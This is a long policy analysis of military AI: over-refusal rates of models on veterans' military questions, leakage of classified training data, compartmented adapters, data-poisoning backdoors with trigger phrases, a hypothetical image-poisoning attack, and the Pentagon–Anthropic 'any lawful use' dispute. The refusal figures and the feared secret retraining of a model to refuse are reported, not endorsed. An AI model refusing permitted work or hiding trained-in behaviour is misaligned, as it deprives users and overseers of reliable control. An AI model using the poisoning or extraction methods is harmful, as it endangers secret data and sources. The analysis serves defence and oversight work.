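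These notices record what units wanted to buy. McFaul and Bresnick caution that the notices do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The congressional investigation that IANS describes did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the Chinese military is likely using DeepSeek for intelligence, but relies partly on a contractor's claims about its own product.

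The shift also limits what American developers could achieve by closing their models, because a Chinese unit could still download Qwen if Meta stopped releasing weights.

### Why a usage policy stops working after the download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, monitor their requests and close an account once it discovers a breach. These controls are imperfect. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude to generate training data.

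Once a model has been downloaded, the developer has none of these powers. The model is a file that runs without any connection to the developer, and the usage policy is a licence condition. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over that user. ChatBIT became known because its makers published a paper about it. Meta could call the use unauthorised but could not take back the weights.

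The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warn in a joint report that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. A stricter licence for the next version would not remove the copies already in circulation.

A licence still influences companies that a developer can find and sue. Scale had good reason to want Meta's permission because it depends on government contracts and, as Fortune noted, Meta is one of its investors. Meta's ban therefore restrains American contractors, which Meta has chosen to exempt, much more than it restrains the Chinese military.

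### Refusals that survive the download

Ordinary tuning may leave a model's trained refusals almost unchanged. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested this with 221 questions written by US Army veterans, mainly by one with 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans chose realistic, common questions that a model was likely to treat as unsafe.

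The original gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them and EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7%, so tuning on 1.6 million military records barely changed how often the model refused. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and gave a blank response to another 12.8%, which the researchers attribute to separate filters. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest refusal rate of the 31 general models, at 25.8%.

The veterans picked questions likely to cause a refusal, so these figures do not measure how often a soldier would meet one on a normal day. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military law from outside the company, found far fewer refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the benchmark's questions, and no model refused more than 1.7%. Even rare refusals can matter, since they tended to occur on questions about rules of engagement or the treatment of detainees, which a soldier may need answered quickly.

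EdgeRunner's complaint that general models refuse too much has some merit, although the company sells military models and benefits if buyers believe it. A soldier defending a base needs to understand how terrorists operate, and a model that refuses to explain is of little help. But OpenAI gave the same weights to everyone, and a model has no way to distinguish a soldier from an impostor who types the same words. A supplier that knows its customer can relax the safeguards for that customer alone, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

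Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less, so trained refusals restrain a careless or hurried user better than a determined one.

### Keeping the data and depending on the next release

Armed forces have strong reasons to run models themselves. An enemy can destroy a data centre or cut its network connection, and security rules keep classified data off public networks. Ruiz and Sell add that a model hosted by the Army reduces the risk of leaking operational material to commercial companies. AsiaOne reports that members of a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit also considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks.

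Local models can also save money when they run constantly. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a year of ordinary questions to GPT-5 would cost $249 per user, while a system checking a data feed every minute would cost $14,454. A local model has no such fees, but the army has to buy the hardware and pay people to maintain it.

Open weights let a military retrain a model and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. That would have been valuable to the Pentagon in 2026, when it spent months replacing Claude. Open weights still add less control than they may seem to, since Anthropic already had no access to the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

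Yet the Pentagon has mostly chosen to buy from several vendors. According to Fortune (2026), its GenAI.mil platform runs on military versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, more than half of the Pentagon's workforce. For staff with a reliable connection, a stronger model that someone else maintains is often the better choice. The case for EdgeRunner is strongest for users without a reliable connection, such as a medic or a patrol.

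Users of downloaded weights still depend on developers for better models. EdgeRunner can keep gpt-oss-20b indefinitely, but it needs OpenAI or a competitor to release a better starting point. The two House committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese ones at the price and performance the market demands. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which would leave American forces with a weaker selection. The committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

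Running a model in-house also does not keep classified information within its compartments. TRACLM was tuned on unclassified manuals, but an army that tuned a model on secret reports would have to restrict who could query it.

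## The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. It cited an unnamed US defence official. Models on classified networks already process secret reports, but training could also leave parts of those reports in their weights.

The training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of a company's model, according to The Decoder's summary of the story. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see it only rarely, and only with the right security clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon wanted to test how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

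### What has happened since March

There is no public evidence that this training has started, or that the Pentagon has given up the idea. The Pentagon did not publish the contracts behind its May agreements with eight AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the agreements except that they allow all "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text by 20 July. She did not mention training on classified data in any of her ten questions, though the contracts might show whether they allow it.

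Training models on classified data would need secure computers, and companies are building more of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for sensitive intelligence. Such a cloud can also run models that have already been trained, so the deal is weak evidence about the Pentagon's training plan.

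In September, Vincent described the models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform as "military-tuned". But the platform handles unclassified work, and its version of ChatGPT does not use the Pentagon's data for training, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What training could teach a model

In the invented Tarsk case, HERON reported six missile launchers at the warehouse, and a satellite image showed three long vehicles. An experienced analyst might notice that a loaded launcher sits lower on its wheels than an empty one, or that an inflatable decoy has left no tracks. She would have learned this from hundreds of old images whose contents were later confirmed.

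A commercial model has probably seen few such examples, because armed forces keep their best images and the confirmed answers secret. Fine-tuning it on thousands of old images, each labelled with the confirmed answer (loaded, empty or fake), might teach it signs that no manual describes.

Retrieval is a poor substitute for that practice. It could add a recognition guide and a few similar images to the model's input, which would help, but it could not add thousands of worked examples. Retrieval already works well for facts such as the number of launchers, so the best argument for training on classified data is that it can teach skills. However, the examples used to teach a skill can also contain secrets. If HERON was the person who confirmed that a vehicle in an old image was a decoy, the training label reveals something that HERON saw.

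Nobody has published a measurement of the benefit of training on classified data. The Decoder reports that earlier contracts covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data. To show a benefit, a tuned language model would have to beat those specialised image models or do something they cannot, such as explain an image using written reports. The trials on commercial satellite images could test this, but they would show how much a model leaks only if the testers planted invented secrets in the data.

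### Why leaks inside the government are harder to stop

The plan gives reasonable protection against outside leaks. The copy tuned on classified data would stay in the data centre, and the public model would have separate weights, not trained on that data. An outsider would have to steal the tuned weights or break into a classified network, and governments have long experience of preventing such theft and intrusion.

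Inside the network, the people asking questions are legitimate users. Suppose a supply officer is cleared to know about the launchers but not about HERON, and asks how reliable the count of six is. A model trained on information about both replies that the count comes from someone who works in the warehouse. The officer has not tried to steal anything and the model's answer is accurate and helpful, but it has put HERON in more danger.

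Access checks on documents cannot prevent this, because the model's weights don't record which readers are allowed to know which facts. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) states that models often use all the information available to them without "an intrinsic recognition of the access boundaries".

Software could give the model each user's permissions and instruct it to reveal only what they allow, but secrecy would then depend on the model following those instructions. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models have a weak grasp of complicated permissions and that a hostile prompt can override such instructions. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model either to answer or to refuse, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). In a shared military model, however, the right answer to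 a question would depend on the user's permissions.

### How much of its training data a model gives back

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to make four commercial models reproduce books from their training data. In their best result for each model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

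Harry Potter is an extreme case, because the web is full of copies and quotations. Carlini and co-authors found in 2023 that models are more likely to memorise a text the more often it appears in the training data. A report that appears once would be safer than a famous novel. But agencies quote important reports in briefings, assessments and later reports, so the most important secrets may also be repeated most often.

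In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of the risk for ordinary documents. They gave a model the first 32 word fragments of each of 10,000 mathematical texts and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a text as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 1.6% of the texts from a model trained on them, compared with 0.1% from a model that had never trained on them, because some passages are easy to predict. To check their method, they also trained a model 100 times over on a small dataset and recovered 60% of it.

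At a rate of 1.6%, an attacker could recover about 16,000 reports from an archive of a million. The rate for a real archive could be lower, because an attacker would not usually know a report's opening words, although official reports often begin with standard headings. It could also be higher, because the model in the experiment had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and Carlini and co-authors found that larger models memorise more.

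Both experiments counted only near-exact copies, so neither would have recorded a leak when the supply officer learned about HERON from a paraphrase. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) reviews research in which fine-tuned models also seem more vulnerable than models that have had only their initial training, and in which hostile prompts raised the leakage of personal details by up to five times.

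### Three compartments, seven models

An agency could train each model only on documents that all its users may read. Suppose the agency has three compartments, for human sources, satellite images and intercepted calls. An analyst may have access to one (three possibilities), two (three more) or all three (one more). Each of these seven sets of permissions would need its own model.

An analyst may have access to any combination of n compartments, and there are 2ⁿ such combinations. Excluding the one with no access, the agency needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 models. Each compartment is in half of the 2ⁿ combinations, so each document is used to train up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ models.

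| Compartments | Possible sets of permissions | Models trained on each document |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 |

If each training run occupied a computing cluster for a day, training a model for every combination of ten compartments would take almost three years. If the agency then discovered that a report was false or in the wrong compartment, it would have to retrain the 512 models trained on that report.

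In practice, many of these combinations belong to nobody, and an agency with 400 analysts never needs more than 400 models at a time. But people change jobs and gain or lose permissions, and an analyst with a new combination would have to wait for a new model. Training one model per compartment would require only ten models, but no model would learn from both the human report and the satellite image. Finding connections between such sources is one of the main reasons to train on classified data.

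### Other ways to limit the leaks

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each set of permissions | A model cannot reveal documents it never trained on | The possible number of models roughly doubles with each new compartment |
| Add-on weights for each compartment | The model lacks a compartment's knowledge while its add-on is off | Add-ons may work badly together, or make the model much larger |
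| Retrieval with access checks | Documents closed to the user never reach the model | The model gains no new skills, and a wrong label can let a secret through |
| Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training | It limits the influence of any single record | The model performs worse and learns rare facts poorly |
| Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training | It makes a model less likely to reveal a particular secret | Traces can remain in the weights |

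Adapters are weights added to a model without changing its original weights. One layer of a model might multiply its input by a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. The most common method, low-rank adaptation, adds to this grid the product of two smaller ones. If these are 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, they have about 262,000 weights in total, 1.6% as many as the full grid. An agency could train one adapter per compartment and turn on only those the user is allowed to access.

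In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with 21 websites standing in for compartments. They gave a model the first half of a document and measured how well it predicted the rest using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The Mistral model scored 1.9 with access to the add-on for the right website and 28.2 without it, so the restriction did withhold the knowledge.

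Combining add-ons worked much worse. When the software switched on the two most relevant ones together, Mistral's perplexity was 34.8, worse than when it had no access to the right add-on. Each test document came from a single website, so the experiment did not include questions that need two compartments. The result is still a bad sign for an analyst who wants to use several compartments together.

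Shi and colleagues had more success with larger modules. Each dataset owner trains a module alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, which helps the separately trained modules work together later. With seven modules added, the average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks. Even with the mathematics module switched on, they could extract only 0.7% of the mathematical texts.

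The modules increased the model from 7 billion weights to 37 billion, with each adding about 4.3 billion. At that rate, ten compartments would add 43 billion weights to one model, which is far more practical than training 1,023 models. Separating the data can also lower quality. In a smaller test, the modular model scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 using twice as much computing power. With equal computing power, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

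The modular design comes closest of these to what the Pentagon would need. But its modules covered separate subjects, such as news, code and mathematics, while intelligence compartments often hold different information about the same events. The tests do not show whether the modules could connect a report from a human source with an intercepted call.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy control access with a secret key in the user's prompt. The right key activates an add-on trained on the full data, while anyone without it gets one trained to hide personal details. In their tests, the software chose the correct add-on every time. As with ordinary password systems, the design does not address misuse by an authorised user, and a thief with a valid key sees everything until somebody revokes it.

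Sun and colleagues argue that separate add-ons become unwieldy as roles and permission levels multiply. Their method uses one model and adjusts its internal activity to suit the user's permissions. In tests with medical records, the model revealed restricted information in 0.0% to 2.5% of cases. At the higher rate, 1,000 such questions a day would produce 25 leaks, which is too many if one of them could identify a source.

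Retrieval avoids this risk as long as the labels are right, but the Pentagon has doubts about its own labelling. In October 2026 it launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification, and according to a memo, outdated procedures had caused "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Better labels would make retrieval safer, but if the AI put the HERON report in the wrong compartment, the access check would let the wrong people read it.

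Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the training procedure, D a set of reports and D′ the same set with one report removed or added. For every group O of possible resulting models, the guarantee is:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε limits how much one report can change the outcome. With ε = 0.1, ignoring δ, the HERON report can make any outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which gives very little protection. Training software achieves the guarantee by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise.

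Differential privacy protects single records, so it weakens when several records repeat the same information. If 50 reports mention HERON, the limit for all of them together at ε = 0.1 is e⁵, or about 148 times. The noise also makes the model less useful, especially for tasks that depend on exact facts. Shi and colleagues still recommend differential privacy for sensitive data, and it suits the launcher example fairly well, because a model can learn to recognise a decoy from thousands of images without remembering any one of them.

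Removing names before training gives only limited protection. Shaaban and Elmahallawy describe an attack that recovers masked details by having a model generate candidates and then ranking them. In HERON's case, the words "works in the warehouse" could identify the source without a name.

Unlearning is the least reliable of these remedies. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their usefulness. Storing the weights with less precision, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%. If the agency has used add-ons, it can instead delete the document and retrain one add-on, as Fleshman and colleagues propose.

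For most intelligence work, the safest arrangement would be to keep facts in a retrieval system and use training only to teach skills, with separate add-ons or modules where the training examples are themselves sensitive. This arrangement would miss some of the connections that a model trained on everything might find.

### Poisoned training data

An enemy might also try to plant harmful documents in the training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. 250 of these documents were enough to corrupt models of every size tested, but 100 did not work reliably.

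The attack needed no more documents for the largest model than for the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. Gibberish is also easier to notice than an occasional failure to detect a launcher.

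A classified network keeps most outsiders from adding files, but a lot of intelligence comes from observing adversaries, who could plant misleading training data without breaking into the network. For example, an army could paint the same small mark on 250 ordinary lorries and park them where satellites will photograph them. Analysts would correctly label the lorries harmless, and a model trained on the images might learn to treat the mark as a sign of a harmless vehicle. The army could then paint the mark on its launchers. The 2025 study tested text rather than images, so the number 250 may not apply to images.

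The commercial model may also have been trained on poisoned data from the public web before the Pentagon receives its copy. The US defence act for 2026 includes security requirements for military AI that cover poisoned training data and stolen models, according to *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that campaigned for the provision. Records of where each training example came from would also help, because the Pentagon could then retrain without a suspicious source and compare the two models.

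### Whether the weights become classified

US rules already cover new documents based on classified ones. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, treats "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" classified information as derivative classification, and the new document carries the markings of its sources. Model weights that can reproduce a secret report seem to fit this description. It is less clear whether the description covers weights that retain only a skill learned from classified data, and the Pentagon has not publicly explained how it would classify either kind.

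The cautious rule would give the weights the same classification as the most secret document in the training data. One top secret report among a million unclassified manuals would then keep the model off every network below that level. The developer could not take the trained copy back or use it to improve its commercial products, even if it legally owned that copy.

Tuning would also have to start again with each new model, because an add-on works only with the weights it was trained for. The Pentagon's Emil Michael wants models from several companies because "every month this industry changes", Vincent reports. The Pentagon could reuse its data for each model but would have to pay for the training and security tests every time. It might be tempted to keep an old tuned model when a better one was available, or to rely on one supplier again.

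### Testing a model that outsiders may not use

Outside researchers usually find a model's faults by sending it thousands of questions, but only cleared testers could do that with a model on a classified network. The defence act for 2026 gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). Section 6603 of the act deals with how intelligence agencies' AI policies apply to publicly available models on classified systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*). Warren asked what internal tests the Pentagon uses to compare models from different providers.

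The testers could measure leaks by adding 1,000 invented reports to the training data, then posing as users without permission and trying to extract their contents. If none leaked, they could be 95% confident that the true rate for similar reports was below about 0.3%. In an archive of a million reports, that could still mean up to 3,000 leaks. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need to plant about 3 million reports and find no leaks.

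The developer could train a second copy of the model by the same method on invented reports and let outside researchers at universities attack it. They could then publish the leak rate and compare remedies without seeing classified data. This would test the training method but not the real data, so it could not reveal a poisoned image or a report in the wrong compartment. The Pentagon's trials on unclassified data would be a good time to try it.

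### Keeping military and commercial models apart

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that military AI systems may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models. Commercial models train on large amounts of personal data, which can be used to find and track people. Because the models are widely available, adversaries can use the same capabilities. Building military systems on them also gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems, for example by planting poisoned text on the public web.

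The Pentagon's plan keeps secrets out of the commercial model, but the military copy starts with everything the commercial model has learned, including the effects of any poisoned training data. An adversary could also test attacks on the commercial model, then try the successful ones on the military copy.

The usual objection to purpose-built models is that they are weaker. The Army's experience with TRACLM supports this, since a newer general model scored higher without any Army training. The Army's publications also contain far too little text to train a model from scratch, so a military model built from scratch would need huge amounts of public text too, and would bring back many of the risks that separation was supposed to remove. Michael worries that soldiers would be worse equipped if they relied on a model that had not kept up with the frontier.

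That reply is convincing for a general assistant that writes reports and answers questions, but much weaker for recognising objects in images, where small specialised models often do as well or better. A separate model that only labels a launcher as loaded, empty or fake could be trained on classified images without giving a supply officer a way to find out where HERON works.

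## Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" term

In March 2026, Pentagon officials were discussing whether to train models on classified data. They were also removing Anthropic, the first frontier developer to reach their classified networks. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the government was allowed to do this.

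### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions, according to the District Court, but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

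Under these restrictions, Claude could still summarise the reports and rank the sites in the hypothetical Tarsk case, because officers choose the target. It could not control a missile battery that found the warehouse and fired on it without a person making the decision.

Both restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when the Pentagon awarded the company its agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

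### From the January memo to the ultimatum

In an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic to accept this term in a negotiation, and the order extended it to every supplier.

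Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. On 15 January Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of "how these particular models behave", and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

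Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

When they met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would be calling Claude a risk in one case and essential in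 the other.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The order to stop using Claude and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers'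 emails. Government lawyers later conceded in court that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this ban.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Michael argued that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in law, asked for a role in approving operations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited the question that an Anthropic executive had reportedly asked about the Venezuela raid. By then Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the raid.

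Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a 2010 law covering the Pentagon's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice of the designation under the 2018 law on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until 19 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

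Within days, agencies with no part in the military dispute stopped using Claude, including the Treasury, the government's personnel office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

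### Replacing Claude in classified systems

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had given the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority over challenges under the 2018 law. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the District Court in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The trade publication MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

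The replacement therefore went ahead. The 180 days ran out at the start of September. Michael gave the latest figure on 10 September, when he said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, as Vincent reports. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. Michael had reason to praise the result because he had written the memo that justified Anthropic's exclusion, so users' own accounts or test scores would be better evidence.

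The slow replacement confirms that the Pentagon had come to depend on a supplier with which it disagreed, which is a weakness in wartime. But it also means that the Pentagon kept running Claude on its most sensitive networks for months after calling it an unacceptable threat. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in its emergency motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

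### The case for Anthropic's limits

On weapons, Anthropic argues that current models are too unreliable. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A developer has some standing to make this judgement because it has seen the model fail in training and testing. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, Claude scored much lower on military judgement when apparently credible reports contradicted each other, as they often do in war.

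A model's mistakes can also spread more widely than a person's. A tired gunner who mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier does so once, but a thousand drones running the same model may all make that mistake on the same morning, before anyone has understood what went wrong.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. An analyst might need an hour to combine purchased location records, social media posts and public documents into a profile of one person. At that rate, profiling a city of a million people would take 500 analysts a year, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. If a model can produce each profile for 10 cents, profiling the whole city would cost $100,000. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

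The argument about weapons depends on how reliable current models are, so it should weaken as models improve. The Pentagon could also test reliability itself and decide when a model is good enough. The argument about surveillance will not weaken in the same way, because better models make surveillance cheaper. Its weak point is that filling gaps in the law is normally Congress's job. Anthropic can answer that it only declined to supply the model for a surveillance system and was not trying to stop anyone from building one.

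### The case for the Pentagon's refusal

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict how the armed forces fight, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement.

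Even if the Pentagon wanted neither use, it had a reason not to promise to avoid them, because a promise has to be interpreted, sometimes quickly. Suppose software on a warship shoots down incoming missiles automatically and one of the objects it is tracking turns out to be a crewed aircraft. Anthropic and the Navy might disagree about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself, but a commander still has good reason not to want to depend on such a call.

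The difficulty would grow if other suppliers also set restrictions. If 20 companies each set two, a commander would have 40 contract terms to check before an operation.

The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic could build its views into a future model. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" and argued that the military cannot fully inspect what it buys, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. In the appeals court, government lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

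Anthropic said that giving up the two limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A customer might reasonably wonder whether a company with that conviction, if pressed into signing, would train its next model to refuse anyway. The weakness in this argument is that every developer can do the same, and one that planned to do it secretly would be unlikely to announce its objections beforehand.

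The argument about democratic control is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it needed the argument about altered models to call Anthropic a security risk. The two courts disagreed about how much evidence that second argument requires.

### What the two laws cover

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
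| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who hears the first challenge | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld on 25 September 2026 |

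Suppose Anthropic trained its next Pentagon model to refuse to launch a weapon without a person's approval, and said so in the model's documentation. An American company that openly describes its product is hard to call an adversary and has subverted nothing, so the 2010 law would not apply. Whether the 2018 law applies would depend on whether "manipulate" implies hostility or deceit.

### Judge Lin's ruling

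Lin concluded that Congress wrote the 2010 law to deal with hidden sabotage, such as malicious code from a supplier. An open argument about contract terms was unrelated to such sabotage. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

The government's account of the risk also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updated models, and the government eventually told the court that access to a deployed model was not its "true concern". By then Anthropic had supplied unrebutted evidence that it has no access to deployed models.

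Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps required by law. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work, but he sent the committees identical letters that did not discuss alternatives. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

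Her most far-reaching finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that makes this claim has to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

The government argued that it would have judged Anthropic just as risky if the company had refused the term in private. Lin rejected this for several reasons. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the negotiations became public. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a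 model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation, which makes it hard to call the refusal the cause.

She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the measures took effect. A short exchange might have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

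Anthropic won only in part, because Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a serious problem, but the Pentagon could also have solved it by ending the contract.

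### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The two judges started from the phrase "any person", which covers a friendly American company as well as an enemy. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they then used dictionaries to define "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, but it cites the opinion page by page.

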